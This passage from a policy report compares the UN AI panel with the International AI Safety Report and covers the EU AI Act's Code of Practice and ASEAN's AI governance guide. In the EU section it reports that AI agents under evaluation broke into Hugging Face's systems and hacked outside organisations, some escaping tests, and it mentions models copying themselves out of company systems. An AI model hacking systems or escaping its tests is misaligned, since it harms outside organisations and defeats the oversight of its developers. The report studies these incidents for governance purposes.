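The panel warned that stopping this incident did not prove that people could control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

The September brief also defined loss of control, which the July report had not done. Under its definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system if they can't reliably steer, limit or shut it down. This is broader than the Safety Report's definition. If people struggled for a day to stop an AI agent and then succeeded at little expense, the UN definition could cover the incident but the Safety Report's would not. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether a loss of control had happened, with each relying on a report that Bengio had led.

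The reports agree more on biological weapons but differ even more in detail. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, and a survey of 375 biological AI tools that found only 3% had any safeguards. They explain that these findings don't settle how dangerous AI is, because controlled trials of how much AI helps people with weapons-related tasks have had mixed results, and a realistic trial might break national security laws or weapons treaties.

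The UN panel gives the subject one paragraph in a list of evidence gaps. It accepts that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents but calls the extent of the risk poorly understood. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it considers only people and groups outside government, and not state weapons programmes, which have the most money and laboratories.

### The case for a single report

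There is a reasonable argument that governments don't need both reports. Bengio leads both groups, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel while also serving as senior advisers to the Safety Report. Summarising the research twice leaves them less time to do research or help governments test models. Some of the content also overlaps. Both reports discuss the "evidence dilemma", in which governments have to act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late, and both cite evidence from Denmark that AI has had little effect on employment so far.

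Having a second report can also confuse readers. The UN panel points out that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI. An official who read both reports in July would have learned from one that there was no immediate risk of losing control, and from the other that current oversight could not manage the risk. These statements are compatible, because current systems can be too weak to escape control even if the safeguards are poor. But a minister could easily quote whichever statement suited the government's policy.

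The usual justification for two such reports would be that a fast, narrow report and a slow, universal one serve different needs. Governments of countries with frontier AI developers need detailed, current evidence about a few severe risks. Most other governments also need to know about languages, schools, farming and access to computers, and they are more likely to trust scientists whom all UN members could help appoint. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the African countries represented on the Safety Report's advisory panel, whereas a fifth of the UN panel's members come from Africa.

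This argument is convincing about subject and membership, but not about speed. The UN panel published its preliminary report within four months of its first meeting and assessed the OpenAI incident the same summer, while a full edition of the Safety Report takes about a year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl concluded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not keep up, so they began to publish shorter updates in between. Both groups now combine an annual report with short papers on recent developments, which makes them more likely to cover the same events.

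The two reports would be more valuable if they were fully independent, because readers could then check one against the other. Bengio is in charge of both, so a warning that appears in both is weaker confirmation.

### Comparison with the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role than either AI report does. Governments help decide what questions to study, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists still assess the evidence. A government that has approved the summary can't easily dismiss the findings when it negotiates a climate agreement.

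This acceptance takes years to build. According to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an IPCC cycle lasts six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The UN-backed biodiversity panel uses a similar system and needs about three years. An AI report begun at Bletchley on the IPCC's timetable would be ready in late 2029 at the earliest. The Safety Report's judgement that loss of control was not an immediate risk began to look doubtful after about six months.

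Government approval also gives reluctant governments more power. The US and Paraguay could not stop the UN panel's appointment because the Assembly decided by majority. The IPCC works by consensus, so under its procedure the US could indefinitely delay a sentence about an American company's model.

The two AI groups avoid these delays, but governments can ignore their findings more easily. Delegations received the UN panel's report less than a week before the Geneva Dialogue. No government had approved the panel's warnings, so none had to explain why it wasn't acting on them.

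The long IPCC process also benefits the science by leaving time for extensive review. Oweke notes that the UN panel's thematic briefs receive less scrutiny than its annual reports, and the panel released its September brief as an unedited advance version. That was probably right for an incident only weeks old, but governments should be more cautious about basing permanent rules on such a document.

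### How the two groups coordinate

The Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026 partly to complement the UN panel. That edition came out on 3 February, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The UN panel's members did not take office until 12 February.

The UN has a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel and can comment on drafts. The UN panel uses the Safety Report as a source, including for its account of the evidence dilemma and its argument for independent testing. Mila, which helps run the Safety Report's secretariat, says several of its members contributed to the UN report. The Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board also lists the Safety Report's first edition among the resources for a brief on AI deception, which the United Nations University hosts.

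The reports have been well timed so far. In 2026 the Safety Report came out before the New Delhi summit, and the UN report came out before the Geneva Dialogue. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its next annual report for the New York Dialogue in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Governments will therefore also have it at the Geneva summit in June.

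The groups still compete a little for attention. The UN panel calls itself "the first global scientific body on AI" and describes other expert assessments as valuable but limited by geography, subject or lack of continuity. In his foreword to the Safety Report, Bengio calls it the most rigorous assessment available.

Much of the cooperation depends on Bengio and the few other people who work for both groups. His term on the UN panel ends in February 2029. If he leaves, the groups will need a more formal way to share drafts and agree on definitions. They could start with "loss of control", which they define differently although he leads both.

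## The EU AI Act and its code for general-purpose models

The EU is the only one of the four forums that has produced a binding rule on AI. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they put AI on the EU market or if people there use its output, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

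Most of the Act regulates AI according to its use. The law firm Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* describes a system of risk tiers:

- prohibited practices, which have been illegal since February 2025
- high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, education or credit assessment, which must meet strict requirements for data, documentation and human oversight
- lower-risk systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, which must make clear to users that they are talking to an AI

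General-purpose AI models don't fit these tiers, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The Act therefore sets separate duties for their providers. Every provider must document its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because of "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market.

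### The computing threshold

A model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations computers perform. The threshold appears in *Article 51*, an official European Commission copy of the text as amended in July 2026.

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model is:

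6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more per parameter to work out how the parameter should change.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

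6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is 3.6 times the threshold. A model trained on the same amount of data would cross the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters would cross it after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, the provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

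A provider whose model is above the line can contest the presumption by arguing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the line as presenting systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU's scientific panel, which is separate from the UN's.

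The threshold is easy to apply but becoming a poor guide to which models are at the frontier. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be covered. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass it within months.

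The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but the threshold was still 10^25 in late July. If it stays there, the AI Office will have to supervise many models that no one at the Bletchley summit would have considered frontier AI.

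### The four duties

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft and misuse, and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties briefly, and the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can fulfil them. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is specific to systemic-risk models.

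Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety chapter, set out a cycle that a company must complete at least once before releasing a model:

1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity.
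3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail.
4. If they are not acceptable, add safeguards and start again.

The tests have to be realistic. Evaluators need enough time (the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests) and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also try to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a plausible attacker could. Otherwise a company could test a model half-heartedly and conclude that it was harmless.

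The code defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The UN Scientific Panel adopted almost the same definition 14 months later.

The code's security rules require companies to plan for attacks by insiders and by outside groups without state backing. Insiders include AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems. The code compares an outside group of this kind to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A company has to plan for state spies only if it expects them.

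The duty to report incidents has the most precise rules. The first report is due within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

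The reporting period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was directly or indirectly involved in the incident. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing.

### From a promise to legal compliance

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have confirmed that companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way.

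The code states that adherence to it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office can still find a signatory in breach.

A company that promised in Seoul to set risk thresholds, and to stop if it couldn't stay below them, can now use much of the same work to meet a legal duty. METR (2025) shows this overlap in a template based mainly on the code, but also on what companies' existing safety policies have in common.

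The two texts differ in several important ways:

| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | Safety chapter of the Code of Practice (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk thresholds | Companies define intolerable risk, with government input "as appropriate" | Companies define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| When to stop | No development or release if safeguards can't keep risk below the threshold | No development, release or use unless the risks are acceptable; restriction or recall where necessary |
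| Safety framework | Published by February 2025 | Full text to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| Outside evaluation | Internal and external adversarial testing; outside results considered "as appropriate" | Independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Incident reports | No specific duty | First report within 2 to 15 days |

The code is more precise about thresholds than the Seoul commitments. Both say it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one, but many companies' Seoul thresholds were too vague for that. Such wording would be hard to defend under the code. But companies still choose where to put the tiers, so the EU has not created the shared thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul.

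Outside evaluation is now normally required. A company can skip it if the new model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

Companies commit to publishing less under the code than they did in Seoul. There they promised the public a safety framework, whereas the code gives priority to informing the regulator. Outsiders checking whether a company has kept its word may therefore learn less from a document written for the EU regulator than from one written for the Paris summit.

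### Who signed and who declined

Nine of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have accepted the code's safety chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Some of the other 11 may not have a model above the threshold.

By December 2025, neither IBM nor Mistral AI had published the framework it promised in Seoul. The code still requires each company to give the AI Office an unredacted framework if it provides a systemic-risk model, so the EU can obtain a document that the summit's organisers asked for and did not get.

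Meta signed in Seoul but refused to sign the code. It said the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Euronews (2025) reported. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it rejected the EU's detailed account of how to comply and the legal certainty that signing offers.

xAI objected to different parts of the code. It supported the safety chapter but complained that other requirements were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules were "an over-reach", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. Its decision suggests that the safety rules were not the hardest part of the code for every developer to accept.

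The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the code either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. None of the three had signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed them, but they are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

### What the drafters took from the summits

EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so the Act's four duties cannot have come from that summit. The negotiators were already working on rules for general-purpose models before the Bletchley summit.

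The Bletchley Declaration influenced the Act's wording. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to risks identified by "international approaches" and repeats the declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The code's safety chapter cites this recital when it lists the four compulsory risks. The chapter also allows the AI Office to endorse the international network of AI safety institutes as a source of information about risks.

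The chapter never mentions the Seoul commitments, but some of the people who led its drafting had links to the summit process. Bengio, one of its three chairs, also led the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair, co-founded Britain's AI safety institute, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

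In an early 2025 memo, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that the code's drafters had built on commitments made at the summits. Bengio and Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair, were among the memo's many co-authors. Both were well placed to know, though Bengio was hardly a neutral judge of the summits' influence.

Incident reporting, security and model evaluation would almost certainly be in the code even without the summits, because the Act required them. The case for Seoul's influence is strongest on thresholds and the decision to stop. The Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks but not to define risk tiers in advance. The drafters could have taken that idea from the few companies that already had such policies. Seoul probably made it easier to include, because by the time the code was finished, many more companies had promised to do this.

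### Enforcement and the case of OpenAI

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict access to them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

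The AI Office has few people to do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. They pointed out that Britain's institute had attracted experts from leading developers through active recruitment and higher pay, although it had no regulation to enforce.

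On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had recommended.

OpenAI's experience shows how the voluntary and legal systems differ in practice. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and the code in 2025, and its safety framework was one of the six with all the main elements METR looked for. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems.

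The Seoul commitments did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to anyone. Under the code, a company must report a serious cyberattack involving its model within five days and include a root cause analysis in later reports. OpenAI would have to explain what happened and which safeguards failed.

Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. His complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI missed a deadline, because a company can publish a blog post and still report within five days. But if Benifei was right, the EU first learned of the break-in outside the new reporting system, which was designed for such events.

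The Commission then took a firmer public position. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that providers should "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

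*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases, presumably because its duties centre on models that companies offer on the EU market, while some of the agents escaped from tests. The code is broad enough to cover risks during development, before a model goes on sale, and says signatories should track incidents throughout a model's life. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted that text, so they may find it awkward to argue for a much narrower reading. But the code is only a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend it.

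So far, enforcement has consisted mainly of requests, warnings and this investigation, which is the first serious test of whether the EU can use its powers.

### The Digital Omnibus of July 2026

The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main duties for high-risk systems would have begun six days later.

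The Omnibus postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The delay is partly meant to give the EU time to finish the guidance and technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

The postponement did not apply to general-purpose models. The 10^25 threshold and the four systemic-risk duties stayed the same, and enforcement began on 2 August as planned. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against treating the law as a broad pause on AI regulation.

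The Omnibus affected some providers of general-purpose models by making the AI Office the only supervisor of certain AI systems built on them, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. This could help the office trace a problem from a model to the product that uses it, but it also gives a small office more work.

From 2 December 2026, the amendment to the AI Act also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the ban applies to providers of general-purpose generative AI if they don't put reasonable safeguards in place.

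The British government defended Bletchley by saying that other forums were dealing with the harms AI already caused. The EU's rules for AI in hiring and credit were among the best examples of such work, so their delay weakens that defence. They will now take effect 16 months late, while the rules on the most advanced models are already in force.

### Does EU law strengthen the summits' promises?

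There is a strong argument that the code binds companies more firmly than the Seoul commitments did. Those commitments relied on reputation, and some companies still missed the deadline or weakened their promises. A company that has signed the code can still revise its framework, but it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days and explain what changed and why. The framework must also remain at least state of the art. If the AI Office has concerns, it has legal powers to act on them.

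Before the code was finished, the UK government also said it would place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI systems, building on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments. The EU adopted binding requirements first, through a law it had started drafting before either summit.

The evidence that EU law changes how companies behave is weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened their promises to pause by July 2026. By then, the Act's duties had applied for almost a year, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed the code. This doesn't show that the law has failed, because the Commission had no enforcement powers during that year. A better test would be whether the AI Office challenges a framework that no longer contains a credible promise to stop.

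The opposing argument is that binding rules drive away companies and governments that would have accepted voluntary ones. Meta is the clearest example, because it signed in Seoul and then refused to sign the code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. At the Paris summit, JD Vance had cited European regulation as a reason to resist stricter rules on AI. A summit host who wants new promises from companies now has to persuade them that the EU won't later turn those promises into law.

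Despite the resentment, most of the leading American developers signed the code, and Meta remains bound by the Act. The number of full signatories on the Commission's list has fallen from an initial 26 to 21, but the list still includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The political harm is easier to see, since the US government has become openly hostile to the kind of international rules the EU wants to encourage.

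The EU could use the information it now receives to help the other forums more. The AI Office can demand test results that most governments see only if developers choose to share them. The code's chairs urged the office to use its knowledge "much more actively in international fora" while protecting trade secrets and security. Even a summary of common failures, with company names removed, would give the summits and the UN evidence they cannot obtain themselves.

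## ASEAN's voluntary guide and its answer to European law

In early February 2024, while the EU was finishing the AI Act, ASEAN's digital ministers agreed the ASEAN Guide. It advises organisations on how to govern the AI they build or use. The guide is voluntary, and organisations that follow it must still obey national laws.

ASEAN wrote the guide for what it calls traditional AI, meaning systems that recommend, filter or predict. The guide discusses generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, mainly in its recommendations for future work, although ChatGPT had been available for 14 months when the guide was published.

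### What ASEAN asks of companies

The guide has seven principles:

- transparency and explainability: tell people when AI is involved in a decision, and why it reached its result
- fairness and equity: test systems regularly for bias and correct it
- security and safety: protect systems from attack and let people step in to prevent harm
- human-centricity: design AI for people's benefit and avoid tricking them into bad choices
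- privacy and data governance: control who can see data, and when
- accountability and integrity: take responsibility for what the system decides
- robustness and reliability: make sure it copes with errors and unexpected inputs

The guide's practical advice has four parts. The first is internal governance, in which a company decides who is responsible for AI, perhaps with an ethics board that includes lawyers and engineers. Small companies can skip the board if it is too burdensome. The second is a method for deciding how much say a human should have in a decision. The third is operations management, which covers each stage of an AI system, from defining the problem, collecting data, modelling and analysing the results to deployment and monitoring. The fourth is communication, in which companies tell people that they are dealing with AI and give them ways to complain, correct their data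 or ask for a review.

Most of this advice is for deployers, the companies that use AI systems. The AI Act puts most of its duties for high-risk systems on the providers that develop them. ASEAN's choice suits a region where many companies buy their AI from abroad, but a deployer may not know what data went into a model. ASEAN suggests that deployers use their contracts to require suppliers to provide such information, though a small bank has little power to insist on this when its supplier is Google or Microsoft.

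Much of the guide comes from Singapore. Its four parts have the same headings as the Singapore government's 2020 Model AI Governance Framework. Three of the six organisations in the case studies worked in Singapore: the education ministry, a government technology group and a company that predicts hospital bills.

### A lender's scoring system

ASEAN mentions credit scoring as a use of AI that could perpetuate discrimination. Suppose a lender receives 20,000 applications a month for small business loans and wants a model to score them. Under the guide, it would:

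1. State its aim, such as faster and more consistent decisions, and check that the aim fits the seven principles.
2. Estimate the harm by asking how severe it could be, how many people it could affect and how likely it is.
3. Assign the system a minimal, medium or high level of risk.
4. Choose how much control a human should have.
5. Keep a record of the assessment, and repeat it when the model or its purpose changes.

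For the second step, suppose 12,000 of each month's applicants would repay their loans and the model wrongly rejects 5% of them. The model then denies 600 people a month a loan they should have had. A market trader without a loan may have no stock to sell, though the harm is easier to reverse if she can borrow elsewhere.

The third step is hard to apply. Risk is minimal if severity and probability are both low, and high if either is high. ASEAN's grid has only "low" and "high" on each axis, so no square is left for medium risk. ASEAN also sets no figure for a high error rate, so the lender has to decide whether 5% is high. One lender could call the system high-risk because a refusal threatens someone's livelihood, while a competitor with the same model could call it medium-risk because applicants can try other banks.

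The guide offers three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the model only makes recommendations and an employee decides. With a human over the loop, a person supervises the system and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system decides. ASEAN recommends keeping a human in the loop when the severity and probability of harm are both high.

If employees decided all 20,000 applications at five minutes each, the work would take about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly ten full-time staff. The lender might instead let the model approve loans and have employees review refusals, which would take about four people if there were 8,000 refusals a month. ASEAN warns that staff who see a system get most cases right may start to click "approve" without thinking. Employees who each review 2,000 refusals a month would clearly be at risk of this.

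The lender should also check for hidden bias. An applicant's home district can reveal their ethnicity even if the model isn't given it. ASEAN wants companies to avoid basing decisions on characteristics such as ethnicity, but encourages them to use those characteristics to test the results. If the model wrongly rejected 5% of creditworthy applicants overall but 9% of creditworthy women, the lender should find out why and correct it. It should also tell applicants which factors affected the decision and offer them a human review.

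The AI Act lists the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so a lender in Lisbon cannot choose its own risk level. The lender's duties under that part of the Act don't begin until December 2027, but EU data protection law already limits automated credit decisions, so an applicant can go to a regulator. Under the ASEAN Guide, a trader who is refused credit can only use whatever complaint channel the lender has set up, unless national law gives her a better option.

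### The recommendations to governments

ASEAN's five national recommendations are to train workers, support AI start-ups, invest in research, promote tools that help companies apply the guide, and teach the public about AI. Passing an AI law isn't among them, though ASEAN encourages authorities to refer to the guide when they make policy.

At the regional level, ASEAN recommended setting up a working group on AI governance, adapting its guide to cover generative AI, and compiling case studies. Governments have carried out at least the first two, a reasonable record for a voluntary document. These were also the easiest kind to carry out, since neither required a company to change anything.

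### European lobbying and the draft guide

During 2023, the EU and its member states sent officials to at least ten Asian countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines, to argue for rules like those in the AI Act. The Europeans wanted technology companies to disclose copyrighted training material and label AI-generated content. Officials in Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty regulation would hold back innovation.

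The confidential draft that Reuters reviewed that October, by contrast, did not label any use of AI unacceptable. ASEAN asked companies to take cultural differences into account and left most of the details to them and national regulators. The technology companies that received the draft could influence it before the public saw it.

ASEAN kept the cultural allowance in the final guide, noting that a product or topic may be acceptable in one country but not in another. One practical reason is that a single regional definition of harmful content would be hard to write when Thailand, for example, punishes criticism of its monarchy. The allowance could help a minority whose language or customs a foreign model handles badly. A government could also use it to justify censorship, and the guide has no safeguard against that.

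The final guide is closer to European thinking than the reports about the draft suggest. ASEAN consulted the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a voluntary text from 2019 that also has seven headings, including "privacy and data governance". The guide's three risk levels resemble the AI Act's tiers, and even minimal-risk systems keep "information and transparency obligations". But ASEAN left out the AI Act's bans, fixed list of high-risk uses, and fines, which are the parts companies would find hardest to avoid.

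### Testing the Brussels effect

EU officials had reason to expect more. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. A company that sells in the EU has to follow EU rules there, and it may follow them everywhere if making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Companies that already pay to comply may then ask their own governments to impose the same rules on competitors, and some governments copy the EU's rules.

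For general-purpose models, the first part of this theory is plausible. Training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so when a company tests a model under the EU's Code of Practice, users in Jakarta get a model that has been through the same tests. But the company sends its incident reports to the EU's AI Office, and Indonesia's government has no right to see them. Companies can also withhold a product from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that could process images.

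The effect should be weaker for most high-risk uses. A lender that operates only in Indonesia has no European customers and so no reason to follow European rules on credit scoring. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in 2022 that large American companies were especially likely to carry the Act's high-risk rules abroad. Nobody can properly test their prediction until those rules take effect.

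Data protection is the usual precedent for governments copying EU law, but the evidence from Southeast Asia is mixed. ASEAN's guide gives six members' data protection rules as examples. Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore had passed theirs by 2012, four years before the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation. Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam followed between 2019 and 2023, and the Thai and Indonesian laws borrow heavily from the EU's. Indonesia passed its law six years after the EU did, and with a similar delay, some ASEAN members may still copy the EU's 2024 AI Act around 2030.

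### Vietnam's AI law and other national plans

Vietnam has partly imitated the EU's AI Act. Its National Assembly passed a general AI law, the first in ASEAN, on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's lives, health or rights, or the national interest. Medium-risk systems are those that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. The law also has a separate list of prohibited acts.

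Most of Vietnam's AI law resembles the EU's AI Act. Providers classify their own systems, and those with high-risk systems have to meet extra requirements before putting them into use. Companies whose systems were already running have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance. If the Vietnamese government classes credit scoring as high-risk, a lender in Hanoi could face AI-specific duties several months before one in Lisbon.

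Vietnam has borrowed the EU's method of sorting risks but lacks its independent courts and tradition of individual rights. Vietnamese lawmakers paired the duties with a national AI fund and other support for industry. Their definition of serious harm includes harm to national security, which officials in a one-party state may interpret very differently from a European court. Vietnam also had other models to choose from, including South Korea's AI law, so EU influence is only part of the explanation.

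Thailand moved in the opposite direction. Its first draft decree, in 2022, closely followed the EU's proposal, including its categories of prohibited and high-risk uses. In 2025, officials consulted on a looser plan that would let each sector's regulator decide which uses are high-risk. This plan is closer to the voluntary ASEAN Guide, although a regulator's list could still be binding.

The other large members have mostly avoided a European-style law. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and narrow laws, such as its 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates. Indonesia has been preparing presidential regulations on AI ethics and a national roadmap. Malaysia's digital ministry has been working on an AI governance bill, and the Philippine Congress has considered several such bills. In January 2024, the speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives said his country would propose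 a legal framework for AI to ASEAN when it chaired the bloc in 2026. In January 2026, ASEAN's digital ministers instead promised "policy harmonisation" under the working group in their *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration*.

The Brussels effect on legislation in ASEAN countries is weak. One country clearly copied European law, another copied it and then pulled back, and several took their own approaches. European law has influenced vocabulary much more, since regulators across the region now talk about risk levels and human oversight. This shared vocabulary should at least make it easier for a company to reuse its paperwork.

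### What ASEAN has added since 2024

ASEAN ministers approved two more documents in January 2025, an expanded guide for generative AI and a Responsible AI Roadmap (Kao, 2025, *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). The expanded guide, which came only 11 months after the original, covers subjects such as incident reporting, testing and labels that show where content came from. It again follows a Singaporean framework closely. The roadmap sets out steps for governments to take up to 2030.

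The AI Safety Network has a higher political profile. ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration creating it on 26 October 2025. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes a voluntary, non-binding body that will share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards. The leaders left the network's funding and working methods to their ministers. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, led the project as one of its "Priority Economic Deliverables", according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025).

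The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) reported that the network's initial rollout would come by early 2026. By mid-January, Kuala Lumpur had been chosen as the site of its secretariat, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) made the working group the lead on AI policy and gave the network a supporting role. This division makes sense if the network supplies technical advice and the working group turns it into policy. It also means the network has no authority of its own. There is little public evidence so far that the network has tested a model or warned members about a specific danger.

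The Digital Economy Framework Agreement could matter more, because it is a treaty between governments. According to the Inquirer, it covers digital trade, electronic payments, cybersecurity, data flows and cooperation on AI. In July 2026, ASEAN (2026) welcomed the end of negotiations and said it looked forward to a signing at the November summit. A commitment to cooperate on AI is much weaker than a rule about what companies may do with it. But easier data flows could still have a large effect on AI in the region, because developers in small countries would have more local data to train on.

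| Measure | Progress by late 2026 | Evidence that would show it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASEAN Guide | Ministers agreed it in 2024; a working group exists | A public record of which companies follow it |
| Generative AI guide | Ministers approved it in January 2025 | Regulators or large buyers asking for compliance with it |
| Responsible AI Roadmap | Ministers approved it in January 2025 | National policies that follow its steps |
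| AI Safety Network | Leaders' declaration; secretariat to be in Kuala Lumpur | Published tests, or warnings that members acted on |
| Digital economy agreement | Negotiations over; signing planned for November 2026 | Ratification and changes to national law |
| Partnership with Japan on AI safety | Launched in November 2026 | Funded projects with results |

### Japan and the other partners

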